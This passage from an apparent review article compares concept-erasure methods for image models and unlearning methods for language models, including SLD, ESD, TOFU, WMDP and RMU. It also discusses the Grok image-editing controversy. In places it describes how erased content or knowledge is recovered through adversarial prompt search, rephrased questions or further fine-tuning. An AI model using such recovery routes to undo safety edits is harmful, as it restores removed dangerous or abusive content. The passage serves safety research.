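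The detectors are a bigger problem. The team used a classifier of painting styles for Van Gogh, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for the other two. Q16 flags inappropriate content in general, so it would count a bloody but legal boxing match as recovered "illegal activity". A method that removed only crimes could therefore score badly. The 50.7% is the share of pictures that Q16 still flagged as inappropriate after an attempt to erase the words "illegal activity".

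The gap is also narrower when nobody is trying to make the model produce the removed content again. With ordinary prompts, S-GRACE left flagged pictures for 3 of 142 nudity prompts, 7 of 101 violence prompts and 12 of 98 illegal-activity prompts. Q16 gives enough false positives that some of the 19 pictures flagged for violence and illegal-activity prompts may have been harmless.

It is also unclear whether S-GRACE was tuned equally well for every target. One of its settings controls how closely the search stays to the meaning of the target's name. For nudity, the recovery rate in one test was 12.7% with the team's chosen value, 73.9% with the setting switched off and 37.3% with a value five times as high. The researchers report this experiment only for nudity and give the same settings for all nine targets. A value chosen separately for violence might have worked better.

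The less commonly tested harms also had fewer methods to compare. S-GRACE was compared with seven other methods on nudity, three on violence and two on illegal activity.

Yin and colleagues attribute the poor results to the "more complex semantic structure" of violence and illegal activity. When they looked at the pictures from S-GRACE's search step, those for nudity showed the target, but those for violence and illegal activity drifted away from it in every round. The second step therefore retrained the model on the wrong thing.

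Complexity in the ordinary sense cannot be the whole explanation, because S-GRACE also removed "Mickey Mouse standing in front of Cinderella Castle", reducing the scene's recovery rate from 94% to zero in one test. That description is long, but anyone can tell whether a picture matches it. The two-word phrase "illegal activity" covers burglary, tax evasion and many other acts that look nothing alike.

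Even the good result for nudity depends on which tests are averaged. A different kind of recovery test, left out of the average, brought nudity back in 59.9% of cases.

### Thirteen methods on three harms

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of different detectors by using the same visual question-answering model to check for nudity, violence and horror. They also gave each method a comparable description of each harm. The keywords for violence, for instance, were "violence", "fight", "corpse", "weapons" and "blood". Methods that learn from pictures received pictures made with the same keywords.

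The table shows erasure proportions on the I2P prompts for nine of the method variants, each aimed at one harm at a time. Stable Diffusion's negative prompt steers a picture away from words the user lists. AdvUnlearn, like S-GRACE, searches during training for ways to bring the target back. SalUn finds the weights most involved in producing unsafe pictures and retrains them.

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
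|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum | 97% | 99% | 90% |
| Negative prompt | 83% | 95% | 74% |
| SLD, medium | 67% | 88% | 68% |
| SalUn | 97% | 95% | 46% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 94% | 45% |
| Concept Ablation | 48% | 79% | 26% |
| UCE | 65% | 65% | 5% |
| MACE | 65% | 64% | −15% |
| ESD-u | 64% | 18% | 2% |

Eight of the nine methods did about as well on violence as on nudity, or better. The exception is ESD-u, the ESD variant designed for nudity. ESD is the usual baseline in this field, so a comparison that relies on it can make violence look harder than it is for other methods.

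This complicates the transfer claim, because AdvUnlearn and SalUn come from the same literature on nudity tests as ESD, and both removed at least 94% of the violence. Violence may be similar enough to nudity for these methods to work on it, since blood and weapons are also visible objects with short names.

Horror was harder for every method that changes the model's weights, perhaps because it depends so much on mood. In a smaller experiment with the negative prompt, Chen and colleagues steered the model away from one keyword at a time and tested it on about 20 prompts for each related keyword. Steering away from "nudity" removed every unsafe picture from the prompts about nudity and 80% from those about sex. Steering away from "horror" removed only 56% from the prompts about horror and 5% from those about human flesh. The keyword "nudity" therefore seems to capture its harm much better than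 "horror" does.

The judge also makes the horror results look worse than they are. The accuracy figures in Chen and colleagues' appendix imply that it wrongly flags about 13% of pictures that contain no horror. It finds about 95% of the real horror, which annotators saw in 20.67% of the I2P pictures, so it would flag about 30% of the original model's pictures:

$$0.95 \times 0.207 + 0.13 \times 0.793 \approx 0.30$$

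If a method removed all the real horror and changed nothing else, the judge would still flag about 13% of the pictures, and the erasure proportion would be only about 56%. On this estimate, SalUn's 46% is fairly close to the best score a precise method could get. SLD's maximum setting scored 90%, which suggests that it also changed many harmless pictures, perhaps gloomy portraits or dark forests. UCE, MACE and ESD-u scored far below 56%, so they still failed.

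### Fourteen keywords at once

People who run an image service usually want to block several harms together. For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues therefore gave each method all 14 keywords for nudity, violence and horror at once, or pictures generated from those keywords, and counted all the unsafe pictures produced from four sets of prompts. The overall erasure proportion was 5.4% for ESD-u, 70.6% for AdvUnlearn, 71.7% for the negative prompt and 91.8% for SLD's maximum setting.

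ESD can remove much more than about 5% of unsafe content, since ESD-u removed between 64% and 72% of the nudity on I2P when that was its only target. Chen and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers had recommended, and they think the methods that retrain a model, ESD-u most of all, depend on settings chosen for a particular concept. ESD-u also performed better with a long list when its developers trained it on SLD's 20 terms, which reduced flagged pictures from the illegal-activity prompts by about a third.

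A method that needs new settings for each harm does not transfer in practice. Someone who downloads ESD and types in a new list of harms will get a poor result, and won't know it unless they also have a detector for those harms.

SLD's high score came with worse image quality. On ordinary prompts, its FID score (lower is better) was 33.4 at the maximum setting and 24.0 at the medium setting. ESD-u had the best FID, 17.8, but it had erased little. UCE's image quality was about as poor as that of SLD's maximum setting, with an FID of 33.7, yet it removed only 26% of the unsafe pictures.

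### Why Safe Latent Diffusion works on more harms

Schramowski and colleagues designed SLD for all seven I2P categories, and it performs more evenly across harms than most later methods. In their own tests, the strongest setting reduced flagged pictures by 67% to 83%, depending on the category. SLD may work on many harms because its developers tested it on many harms, which would be good evidence that the benchmark influenced the method. But it might simply be a stronger intervention.

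SLD's list of 20 terms does not seem to explain its success. Chen and colleagues replaced it with the short keyword lists they gave the other text-based methods, and SLD still worked on all three harms. ESD-u did much worse than SLD on illegal activity, even with the 20-term list.

With the same 14 keywords, SLD removed 58% of the unsafe pictures at its medium setting, 80% at strong and 92% at maximum. The choice of setting mattered even more on prompts from an automated search for ways to bring unsafe content back. On those prompts, the medium setting removed only 3% of the nudity and 52% of the violence, while the maximum setting removed 94% and almost 100%.

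The medium setting is also fairly even across harms, at 67%, 88% and 68% on the ordinary I2P prompts, and strength doesn't explain this. The reason may be that SLD acts while the model generates each picture, so it needs no training that might suit one concept better than another. The same is true of the negative prompt, a general feature for controlling pictures that people also use to avoid things like blurred hands, and it too worked on all three harms.

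The breadth of SLD's original tests may still have had some influence, because developers who tested only for nudity might have stopped at a weaker setting. The results so far don't rule this out, but steering during generation and its strength explain most of what Chen and colleagues observed.

### Descriptions that avoid the name

Researchers usually test erasure methods with prompts that name the target. *EMMA* also tests prompts that describe a concept without naming it, such as one for a dog that begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". The benchmark covers 206 concepts, including 79 objects and the seven I2P categories.

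Its scores give the share of pictures that do not contain the concept. This flatters every method when the original model cannot draw the concept either. From a long description, for example, the original model failed to produce the right celebrity 92.5% of the time, so there was almost nothing to erase. The table below corrects for this by converting the scores into erasure proportions:

| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, long description | Unsafe content, by name | Unsafe content, long description |
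|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 89% | 50% | 63% | 26% |
| UCE | 82% | 66% | 29% | 15% |
| MACE | 99% | 62% | 65% | 12% |

All three methods work less well when the prompt doesn't name what they are meant to erase, even for ordinary objects such as dogs and bicycles. They also work less well on unsafe content than on objects, whether or not the prompt names it. MACE's erasure proportion falls from 99% for named objects to 12% for unsafe content that isn't named.

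Part of the drop for unsafe content may come from the prompts. EMMA used ChatGPT to write the descriptions, with instructions to keep them "indirect, subtle, and fully safe". People who read the long descriptions picked the right category from five options 89% of the time, compared with 100% for objects. EMMA also judged unsafe pictures with a combination of NudeNet, Q16 and an object classifier, and reported one average for all seven categories. Readers therefore cannot tell from these figures whether sexual content was easier to erase than hate or harassment.

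### Broad categories and their members

"Violence" also differs from "Van Gogh" in being a broad category with many kinds of members. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) studied such categories using harmless objects in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, SEE, sorts 79 everyday objects into 11 classes such as vehicles, food and furniture. Each prompt names an object, with or without one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

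The researchers erased whole classes and then prompted for members of those classes. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles 92% to 95% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 96% for the original model. In seven of the 11 classes, at least 80% of the pictures still showed a member of the erased class, whichever of the six methods was used. The methods did better on single objects. When the target was "car" rather than "vehicle", for example, the object appeared in about 23% to 35% of pictures, down from 92% before erasure.

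Whether an image shows a bus doesn't depend on consent or anyone's intentions, and an ordinary classifier can recognise one. Erasure still failed, because removing the word for a category left its members in place. So when a method fails on violence or illegal activity, the cause may be the breadth of the category more than the social meaning of the harm. A fair test of the transfer claim would compare nudity with a similarly narrow harm, such as pictures of stabbings.

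Saha and colleagues also found a partial remedy in erasing an object's variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one after another, which worked considerably better than erasing them all at once. Developers could try the same with violence by listing its visible forms and removing them in turn. This might improve ESD-u's result with 14 keywords, though nobody in these studies tried it.

Erasing one object also damaged others. The edited models produced the objects they were supposed to keep in only 53% to 68% of pictures, compared with 92% before. Models edited to remove "blue couch", for example, could no longer draw a blue chair. Removing every form of violence this way might also leave a model unable to draw kitchen knives, surgery or rugby.

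SEE has the same limitation as the benchmarks it criticises. The team chose size, colour and material because recognition models can check them automatically. SEE's prompts vary details such as whether a car is red, but none of these changes would affect whether a picture is harmful.

### Hateful symbols

A hateful symbol is a convenient benchmark harm when the test counts how often the symbol still appears. A swastika, for example, has a short name and a distinctive shape, so an erasure method could probably remove it about as well as it removes an ordinary object such as a garbage truck, and a detector could count any swastikas that remained.

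But the symbol also appears on Hindu and Buddhist temples, in films about the Second World War and, crossed out, on anti-fascist posters. Erasing it would remove these uses too, and each removal would improve the score. The score would not change if the model drew a racist caricature without the symbol, because the detector would find nothing.

An operator might accept the loss. A company that makes birthday cards has little need for swastikas of any kind, but a publisher of history textbooks needs them. The right decision depends on who is using the model and for what, which the operator often knows even though the picture does not show it.

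### Consent and the dispute over Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or other revealing clothes without the women's consent, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the photographs showed children. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

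The most common setting of the nudity detector NudeNet ignores bellies and armpits, so it would have missed many of the bikini pictures. A setting that includes them would have caught more, but it would also have flagged the holiday photographs that the same women had chosen to post.

Changing the threshold cannot solve this. A woman might post a picture of herself in a bikini, and a stranger might use Grok to make a nearly identical one from a photograph of her in a coat. A detector that is given only the finished pictures has to treat them alike, however accurate it is. The second picture is harmful because someone else made it without her consent.

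Some of these pictures would count as successes for erasure methods. SLD's medium setting tends to turn a nude figure into one in a bikini, which lowers the nudity score. In the Grok case, the abusers wanted the bikini. The score improves because the picture is less explicit than the nude one the model might have produced, but the woman compares it with her original photograph.

Removing named people would not have helped much either. *EMMA* tests the erasure of 50 celebrities, chosen from the 2,300 whom its detector can recognise. Most people on X are not among them. An editing tool also copies the face from the uploaded photograph, so it can reproduce someone whose name it never learned. Because the benchmark treats celebrities and unsafe content as separate domains, it never tests sexual pictures of recognisable people, the combination that caused the harm here.

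Still, nudity erasure would have prevented some of the worst abuse. A model that cannot draw naked bodies cannot make a fully nude fake of anyone, with or without their consent. For such fakes, a nudity test is therefore a reasonable substitute for a test of consent. Erasure also blocks nude images that their subjects agreed to, but many operators would accept that loss.

X had useful information about the bikini pictures beyond the finished images: the original photographs, the users' requests and the accounts that sent them. Its new rule uses some of this information, since it depends on whether the picture shows a real person and what the user wants done to it. The rule will block a few harmless requests, such as a swimwear company editing a photograph of its own model, but it tracks the actual harm much more closely than a count of exposed body parts does.

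A company can apply such a rule only while the model runs on its own servers. Developers of downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion have to rely on changes to the model itself, which can remove nudity but cannot separate consensual images from nonconsensual ones.

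## Named people, books and invented authors in language-model unlearning

Language-model researchers also began with named targets. Between October 2023 and June 2024, three teams published tests, one built on the Harry Potter books, one on 200 invented authors and one on 200 famous people. These tests use questions with known answers where image tests use a nudity detector. For example, a program can ask who Harry's best friends are and check the reply. The targets also resemble material that a publisher or a private person might ask a company to delete.

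### Harry Potter and copyright

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted to remove copyrighted books from a language model without retraining it from scratch. They chose J.K. Rowling's novels and Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta had released. Training the original model had taken 184,000 hours of processor time, and their unlearning step took about one hour.

The Harry Potter books were a convenient target because they have a definite beginning and end, the model had already learned them in detail, and words such as "Quidditch" in a reply immediately show that it has not unlearned them.

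Eldan and Russinovich found little promise in an obvious way to unlearn a text, which is to train the model to give each next word a lower probability. If a character says "My name is Harry", this training mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". If it penalises "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend, the model switches to "Hermione".

They decided to give the model something else to predict. GPT-4 read passages from the books and listed about 1,500 distinctive expressions with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The team ran Llama on the altered text and recorded its score $b$ for each possible next word. They also trained a copy of Llama further on the books, which made it even more inclined to produce Potter words, and recorded its scores $r$ for the original text. The target score for each word was

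$$g = b - \alpha \max(0,\ r - b)$$

with $\alpha = 5$. If "Ron" scores 8 in $b$ and 9 in $r$, its target score is 3. The team then trained Llama to continue the original text with whichever word had the highest target score. The subtraction resembles the one in ESD's training target.

When asked who Harry Potter was, the altered model described him as a British actor, writer and director. A score for how much its completions revealed about the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, with small losses on general benchmarks. A few traces remained; for example, the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools.

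The method relied heavily on the replacement dictionary. Without it, the method failed even on basic prompts about Harry's best friends. With the dictionary alone, the team could match the full method's familiarity score, but the model did worse on general benchmarks. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the books' distinctive names may have helped, and that non-fiction has fewer of them. This is direct evidence for the claim that the choice of benchmark shapes the method, because the central step depends on a feature of the chosen target. Replacing "Quidditch" with "Skyball" leaves a sensible story, but replacing the names of the elements with invented ones would leave a textbook that no longer taught chemistry.

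### Invented authors and the right to be forgotten

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) thought Harry Potter was the wrong kind of target, because a character who appears in countless documents is very hard to remove and famous people need removal less than private ones. They had in mind someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article who invokes the right to be forgotten under European data protection law.

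Testing on real private people would have raised its own privacy problems, so the team had GPT-4 invent 200 authors. The team specified details such as each author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations, and GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author. The team trained existing models on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set contains the pairs for 2, 10 or 20 authors, and the retain set contains the rest.

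Because the invented authors appeared nowhere else, the team could train a second model on the retain set alone. This "retain model" shows how a model behaves if it has never encountered the authors that the first model is meant to forget.

To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question $q$:

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

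Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents adjust for the answers' lengths. A low ratio means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, for example that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction and not romance. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retain model. Its p-value, called forget quality, is high when the test finds little evidence that the two sets of ratios differ. A high p-value does not show that they are the same, and it is especially weak evidence for the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions.

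None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried was good enough. With two authors to forget, forget quality never reached the usual threshold of 0.05. With more authors, some methods reached the threshold but left the model unusable. One model answered a question about an author's career with "running running running". Methods soon improved, and in June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors. By December 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

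### Famous people whom models already know

In TOFU, researchers have to teach a model the facts before removing them. *RWKU* (2024) avoids this step by taking 200 famous people from Wikipedia as its targets. Its developers kept only questions that several open models could already answer. The benchmark has 13,131 tests of whether a model has forgotten the targets and 11,379 tests of neighbouring knowledge that it should keep.

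RWKU tests whether a model can forget famous people. A request to forget a named person resembles a privacy request, but Maini and colleagues considered removal least important for famous people. Fame makes the test possible, as it does for celebrities in image erasure, because a model may know too little about a private person to test forgetting.

### Raising one loss and holding down another

Most unlearning methods that retrain a model start from a measure of how badly it predicts an answer. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made up of $|a|$ tokens, which are words or parts of words, this loss is

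$$\ell(q,a) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives each one a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Ordinary training lowers the loss. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, $S_F$. A common extension, gradient difference, also keeps it low on the retain set, $S_R$, by minimising

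$$-L(S_F) + L(S_R)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over a set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, describe most training-based methods as variations on this two-part objective.

Gradient ascent increases a loss that has no upper limit, so training can keep pushing the model away from the correct answer long after it has stopped giving that answer. The damage spreads to other text, and the model begins to produce nonsense.

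*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a remedy, NPO. It adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, by keeping only the worse one. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)$$

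where $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. This expression cannot fall below zero, a limit that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits for NPO's greater stability.

The gradient shows why the limit helps. NPO pushes against each answer in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $\rho = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent make the same update. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. NPO's updates therefore weaken as the model forgets. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

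Both methods need a clear boundary between what the model should forget and what it should retain, because every term in their formulas is an average over examples that somebody has already put in the forget set or the retain set. An example in both sets would push the model in opposite directions, and the formulas do not directly address facts that appear in neither. The boundary is easy to draw for TOFU, where every question concerns a single author, but harder for real people, whose facts overlap. For example, a question about who directed the film of Stephen King's novel *The Shining* is also about Stanley Kubrick.

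Maini and colleagues recognise this limit. They note that finding the right forget set is a major problem in practice, which TOFU avoids by supplying one. They also leave out the unlearning of bad behaviour, which they regard as part of alignment, a separate field.

### Questions that cross the edge

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their methods with separate forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, appeared in 31% of the papers. The researchers then made small changes to popular benchmarks, using questions an ordinary user might ask rather than deliberate attacks.

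In one experiment, two TOFU questions were joined into a single prompt. One asked for the name of an author born in Astana, whom the model was supposed to forget, and the other for the name of an author born in Accra, whom it was supposed to remember. A model that was never trained on the first author makes up an answer to that question and gets the other right. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, let both through, and the model named both authors.

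Both methods had done well on the retain questions when Thaker and colleagues asked each one separately. Gradient ascent scored lower on the separate questions, but its scores barely changed when the questions came in pairs. The standard test therefore did not show this advantage of gradient ascent, which researchers usually regard as a weak method.

The team found a similar problem in WMDP's test of retained knowledge. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", which should make no difference to someone who knows the right answer. An unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28%, while the original model's generally rose.

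Thaker and colleagues also "solved" TOFU without changing the model. Their filter replaces a reply with a refusal if the question or the reply contains the full name of a forgotten author. It blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% in the largest, and left every retain answer intact. It worked because almost every question-and-answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name.

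The filter does not meet TOFU's own standard, because it refuses to answer where a model that had never seen the author would make something up. But it shows how much of the task can be solved by matching names. It would do little to protect a real person if a question identified her by her job and street instead of her name, and it would also block questions about other people with the same name.

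RWKU has the opposite problem, because the facts a model should forget are not clearly separated from the facts it should keep. It tests whether a model can forget a famous person and still answer questions about closely related people and events. Thaker and colleagues point out that questions about the person and questions about these related topics may depend on the same facts, so a perfect score on both may be impossible. The methods RWKU's developers tested could not do well on both at once.

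### Forgetting one form of a fact

Changing the form of a question can also recover knowledge that seemed lost. The Harry Potter model learned from continuous prose, but Thaker and colleagues cite an earlier test in which it correctly answered multiple-choice questions about the books. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that the model also described Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape when asked about them in Russian.

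Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured this effect using the famous people in RWKU. They tested the same facts with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice questions, and recorded how much unlearning reduced the probability of the correct answer. One method, rejection tuning, trains a model on questions paired with answers such as "I don't know". It reduced the probability by 58% for direct questions, 34% for fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% for multiple-choice questions.

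Gradient ascent on ordinary prose reduced the probability of the correct answer by 49% on fill-in-the-gap questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions. NPO produced a similar drop. Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods suppress particular words but leave the fact in place. For example, training may make a model less likely to write "1947" as the year of Stephen King's birth without making it less likely to write "A", the label of the correct option.

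Multiple-choice tests somewhat understate forgetting, because a model with no relevant knowledge can still pick the correct answer by chance. If the original model gave the correct letter a probability of 0.8 and there were four options, complete forgetting would reduce this to 0.25, a fall of 69%. Reductions of 5% and 20% are still far smaller than that.

These results weaken the claim that a method has removed a fact, even for the convenient targets. They also complicate the transfer claim. If a method works on one question about Stephen King but fails on another, its failure on a different harm may have little to do with the difference between famous people and hazards.

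Ye and colleagues propose a method that redirects the model's internal representation of one concept to another, for instance from Stephen King to Donald Trump. It works on more kinds of question than the older methods, but it still needs a name to start from and a harmless substitute, as do several methods for erasing concepts from images.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Later benchmarks address some of these problems. A survey by Xu and colleagues lists 15, including one with overlapping documents, one with a series of requests, and Ye and colleagues' test with varied questions. At least nine of the 15 still concern people, authors, books or other privacy and copyright targets. WMDP is the only one whose target the survey describes as a hazard.

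Unlearning targets now also include topics as well as names. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested erasure on 18 concepts, 11 of them from earlier studies. Harry Potter is still among them, and the other 17 are golf, baseball, gambling, Halloween, Valentine's Day, Ancient Rome, Greek culture, the Republic of Ireland, the Second World War, COVID-19, artificial intelligence, guns, cannabis, heroin, pornography, Nazism and uranium.

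The EMBER method edits embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. To erase a concept, it looks for patterns shared by tokens that appear in 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept but not in 300 unrelated ones, and subtracts those patterns. After EMBER erased Harry Potter from the model Gemma, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry.

EMBER works best alongside other methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, combining it with RMU reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts from 84.4% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on related topics fell from 92.4% to 81.6%. Methods can therefore succeed on multiple choice if developers tune them for it, as this team did. However, further training on paragraphs about the concept brought accuracy back to 47%.

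The list is broader than TOFU's and includes some dangerous subjects. But the main results are averages over all 18 concepts, so they do not show whether uranium was harder to erase than golf. Uranium is also a topic rather than a hazard in itself, so a model that forgot uranium's atomic number would score better on this test without becoming any safer. And because EMBER relies on words distinctive of a topic, it would have little to edit if the dangerous part of a procedure used only common words.

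### What an exact comparison can show

The best argument for invented authors is that they let researchers compare an unlearned model exactly with one that never saw the data. Thaker and colleagues criticise TOFU but partly accept this argument. They recommend that researchers focus on removing material added late in training, where training the reference model is feasible, and call the suppression of general topics "censorship" or "alignment" instead of unlearning.

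Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined nine unlearning methods and 16 measures in one system, *OpenUnlearning*, and used invented authors to test the measures. They trained 30 models that had learned certain facts and 30 that had not, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The truth ratio scored 0.95, while ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the correct answer, scored 0.79. Running the same check on Harry Potter would require comparable models that had never been trained on text about him.

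The comparison also reveals when a method forgets too much. Dorna and colleagues scored eight methods on forgetting, on privacy and on how well the model still worked. Privacy here means that an outsider cannot tell from the model's behaviour that it once trained on the forgotten authors. The first four columns of the table show their results for four methods and the retain model. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. The last column recalculates the overall score, a harmonic mean, without privacy:

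| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first of the eight methods overall because it behaves most like a model that was never trained on the authors. Gradient difference ranks last because it makes the correct answers so unlikely that their low probability reveals the deletion. Without the privacy score, gradient difference ranks first and the retain model does worse than all four methods.

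The right ranking of unlearning methods depends on the reason for removing the information. Someone who invokes the right to be forgotten may not want the model to reveal that it once knew about them. A developer who removes instructions for making a poison has no reason to hide the removal, and might want the model to do worse at the task than a model that never learned it. A method chosen for its overall score on TOFU is therefore suited to privacy, even if the developer wants to use it for safety.

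Models also learn about invented authors differently from how they learn most things. They are trained on the authors through 4,000 tidy question-and-answer pairs near the end of training, whereas they learn chemistry from many documents throughout training. Successfully removing the invented authors is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove chemistry.

In principle, a developer could make an exact comparison for a real hazard by training a reference model without any documents about that hazard. Xu and colleagues describe such retraining as often infeasible, and add that a fact or an ability may come from records that nobody has identified. The reference model might also be dangerous, just as CommonCanvas could still draw Mickey Mouse after its developers left out unlicensed pictures of him.

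Researchers could instead invent a hazard, such as a fictional poison made from fictional ingredients, and train a model on it, as Maini and colleagues did with fictional authors. That would give them an exact reference that takes little compute to produce. But a fictional poison would have no connection to the rest of chemistry, while a model can often derive how to make a real one from ordinary chemistry it is supposed to keep.

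## Removing dual-use knowledge

Dangerous biology has few terms of its own, unlike the Harry Potter books. Someone developing a vaccine and someone planning an attack would read many of the same papers and rely on the same facts about how a virus spreads. A developer sorting those papers into a forget set and a retain set could reasonably put many of them in either.

Hazardous and harmless knowledge also overlap in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token of a text. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, points out that harmless and hazardous work share terminology and sentence structure, so a model represents them similarly, especially in its early layers. Its representations of requests to attack a computer system and requests to defend one differ mostly in later layers, where it has combined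 the words into a whole request. The model also uses the same weights for many subjects, so a change that damages hazardous knowledge can damage related legitimate expertise.

### A public test of hazardous knowledge

A public quiz on how to build a weapon would help people build one, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge that is close to the hazard instead. The paper distinguishes general science that a model should keep, detailed instructions that nobody should publish, and expert knowledge in between. Its test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), covers the expert knowledge, on the theory that a model without that knowledge would be little help with the instructions.

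The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, down from 4,157 in the first release. Each question has four possible answers. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team dropped any that specialists considered sensitive. The work cost more than $200,000.

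According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

The team also checked whether the public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous ones. It tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions it had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both times, accuracy was similar on the private and public questions. WMDP therefore seems to represent more dangerous facts reasonably well, but the private questions were also multiple choice, so this check provides little evidence about how much practical help a model could give.

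### How RMU scrambles a subject

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Gradient ascent and NPO work on the probabilities of a model's answers, whereas RMU works on its activations partway through the network. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in S_F}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in S_R}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M(t) - M_0(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

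where $M(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in one chosen layer, $M_0(t)$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The vector $u$ has length 1 and random entries, which the program draws once and then leaves fixed. The number $c$ sets how large the target is, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set $S_R$ receives relative to the forget set $S_F$.

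Suppose an activation had only two numbers, $u$ was (0.6, 0.8), and $c$ was 10. Training would push the activation for every token in the forget set towards (6, 8), whatever the text was about. The later layers would then receive large, meaningless numbers that they could not easily process. On the retain set, training keeps the activations where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

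For biology, the forget set consists of research papers that the experts had used to write the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues did not train on the questions themselves, because they wanted a method that could remove a whole subject using only a limited sample of it. They also collected texts on neighbouring subjects to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopedia articles, because training on the neighbouring texts tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. Wikitext avoids this overlap between subjects, which makes dual-use knowledge difficult to remove.

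The table shows accuracy before and after RMU on three models. Guessing would score 25%, and MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. They left its accuracy on WMDP biology between 44% and 60%, and reduced its MMLU score to between 41% and 51%.

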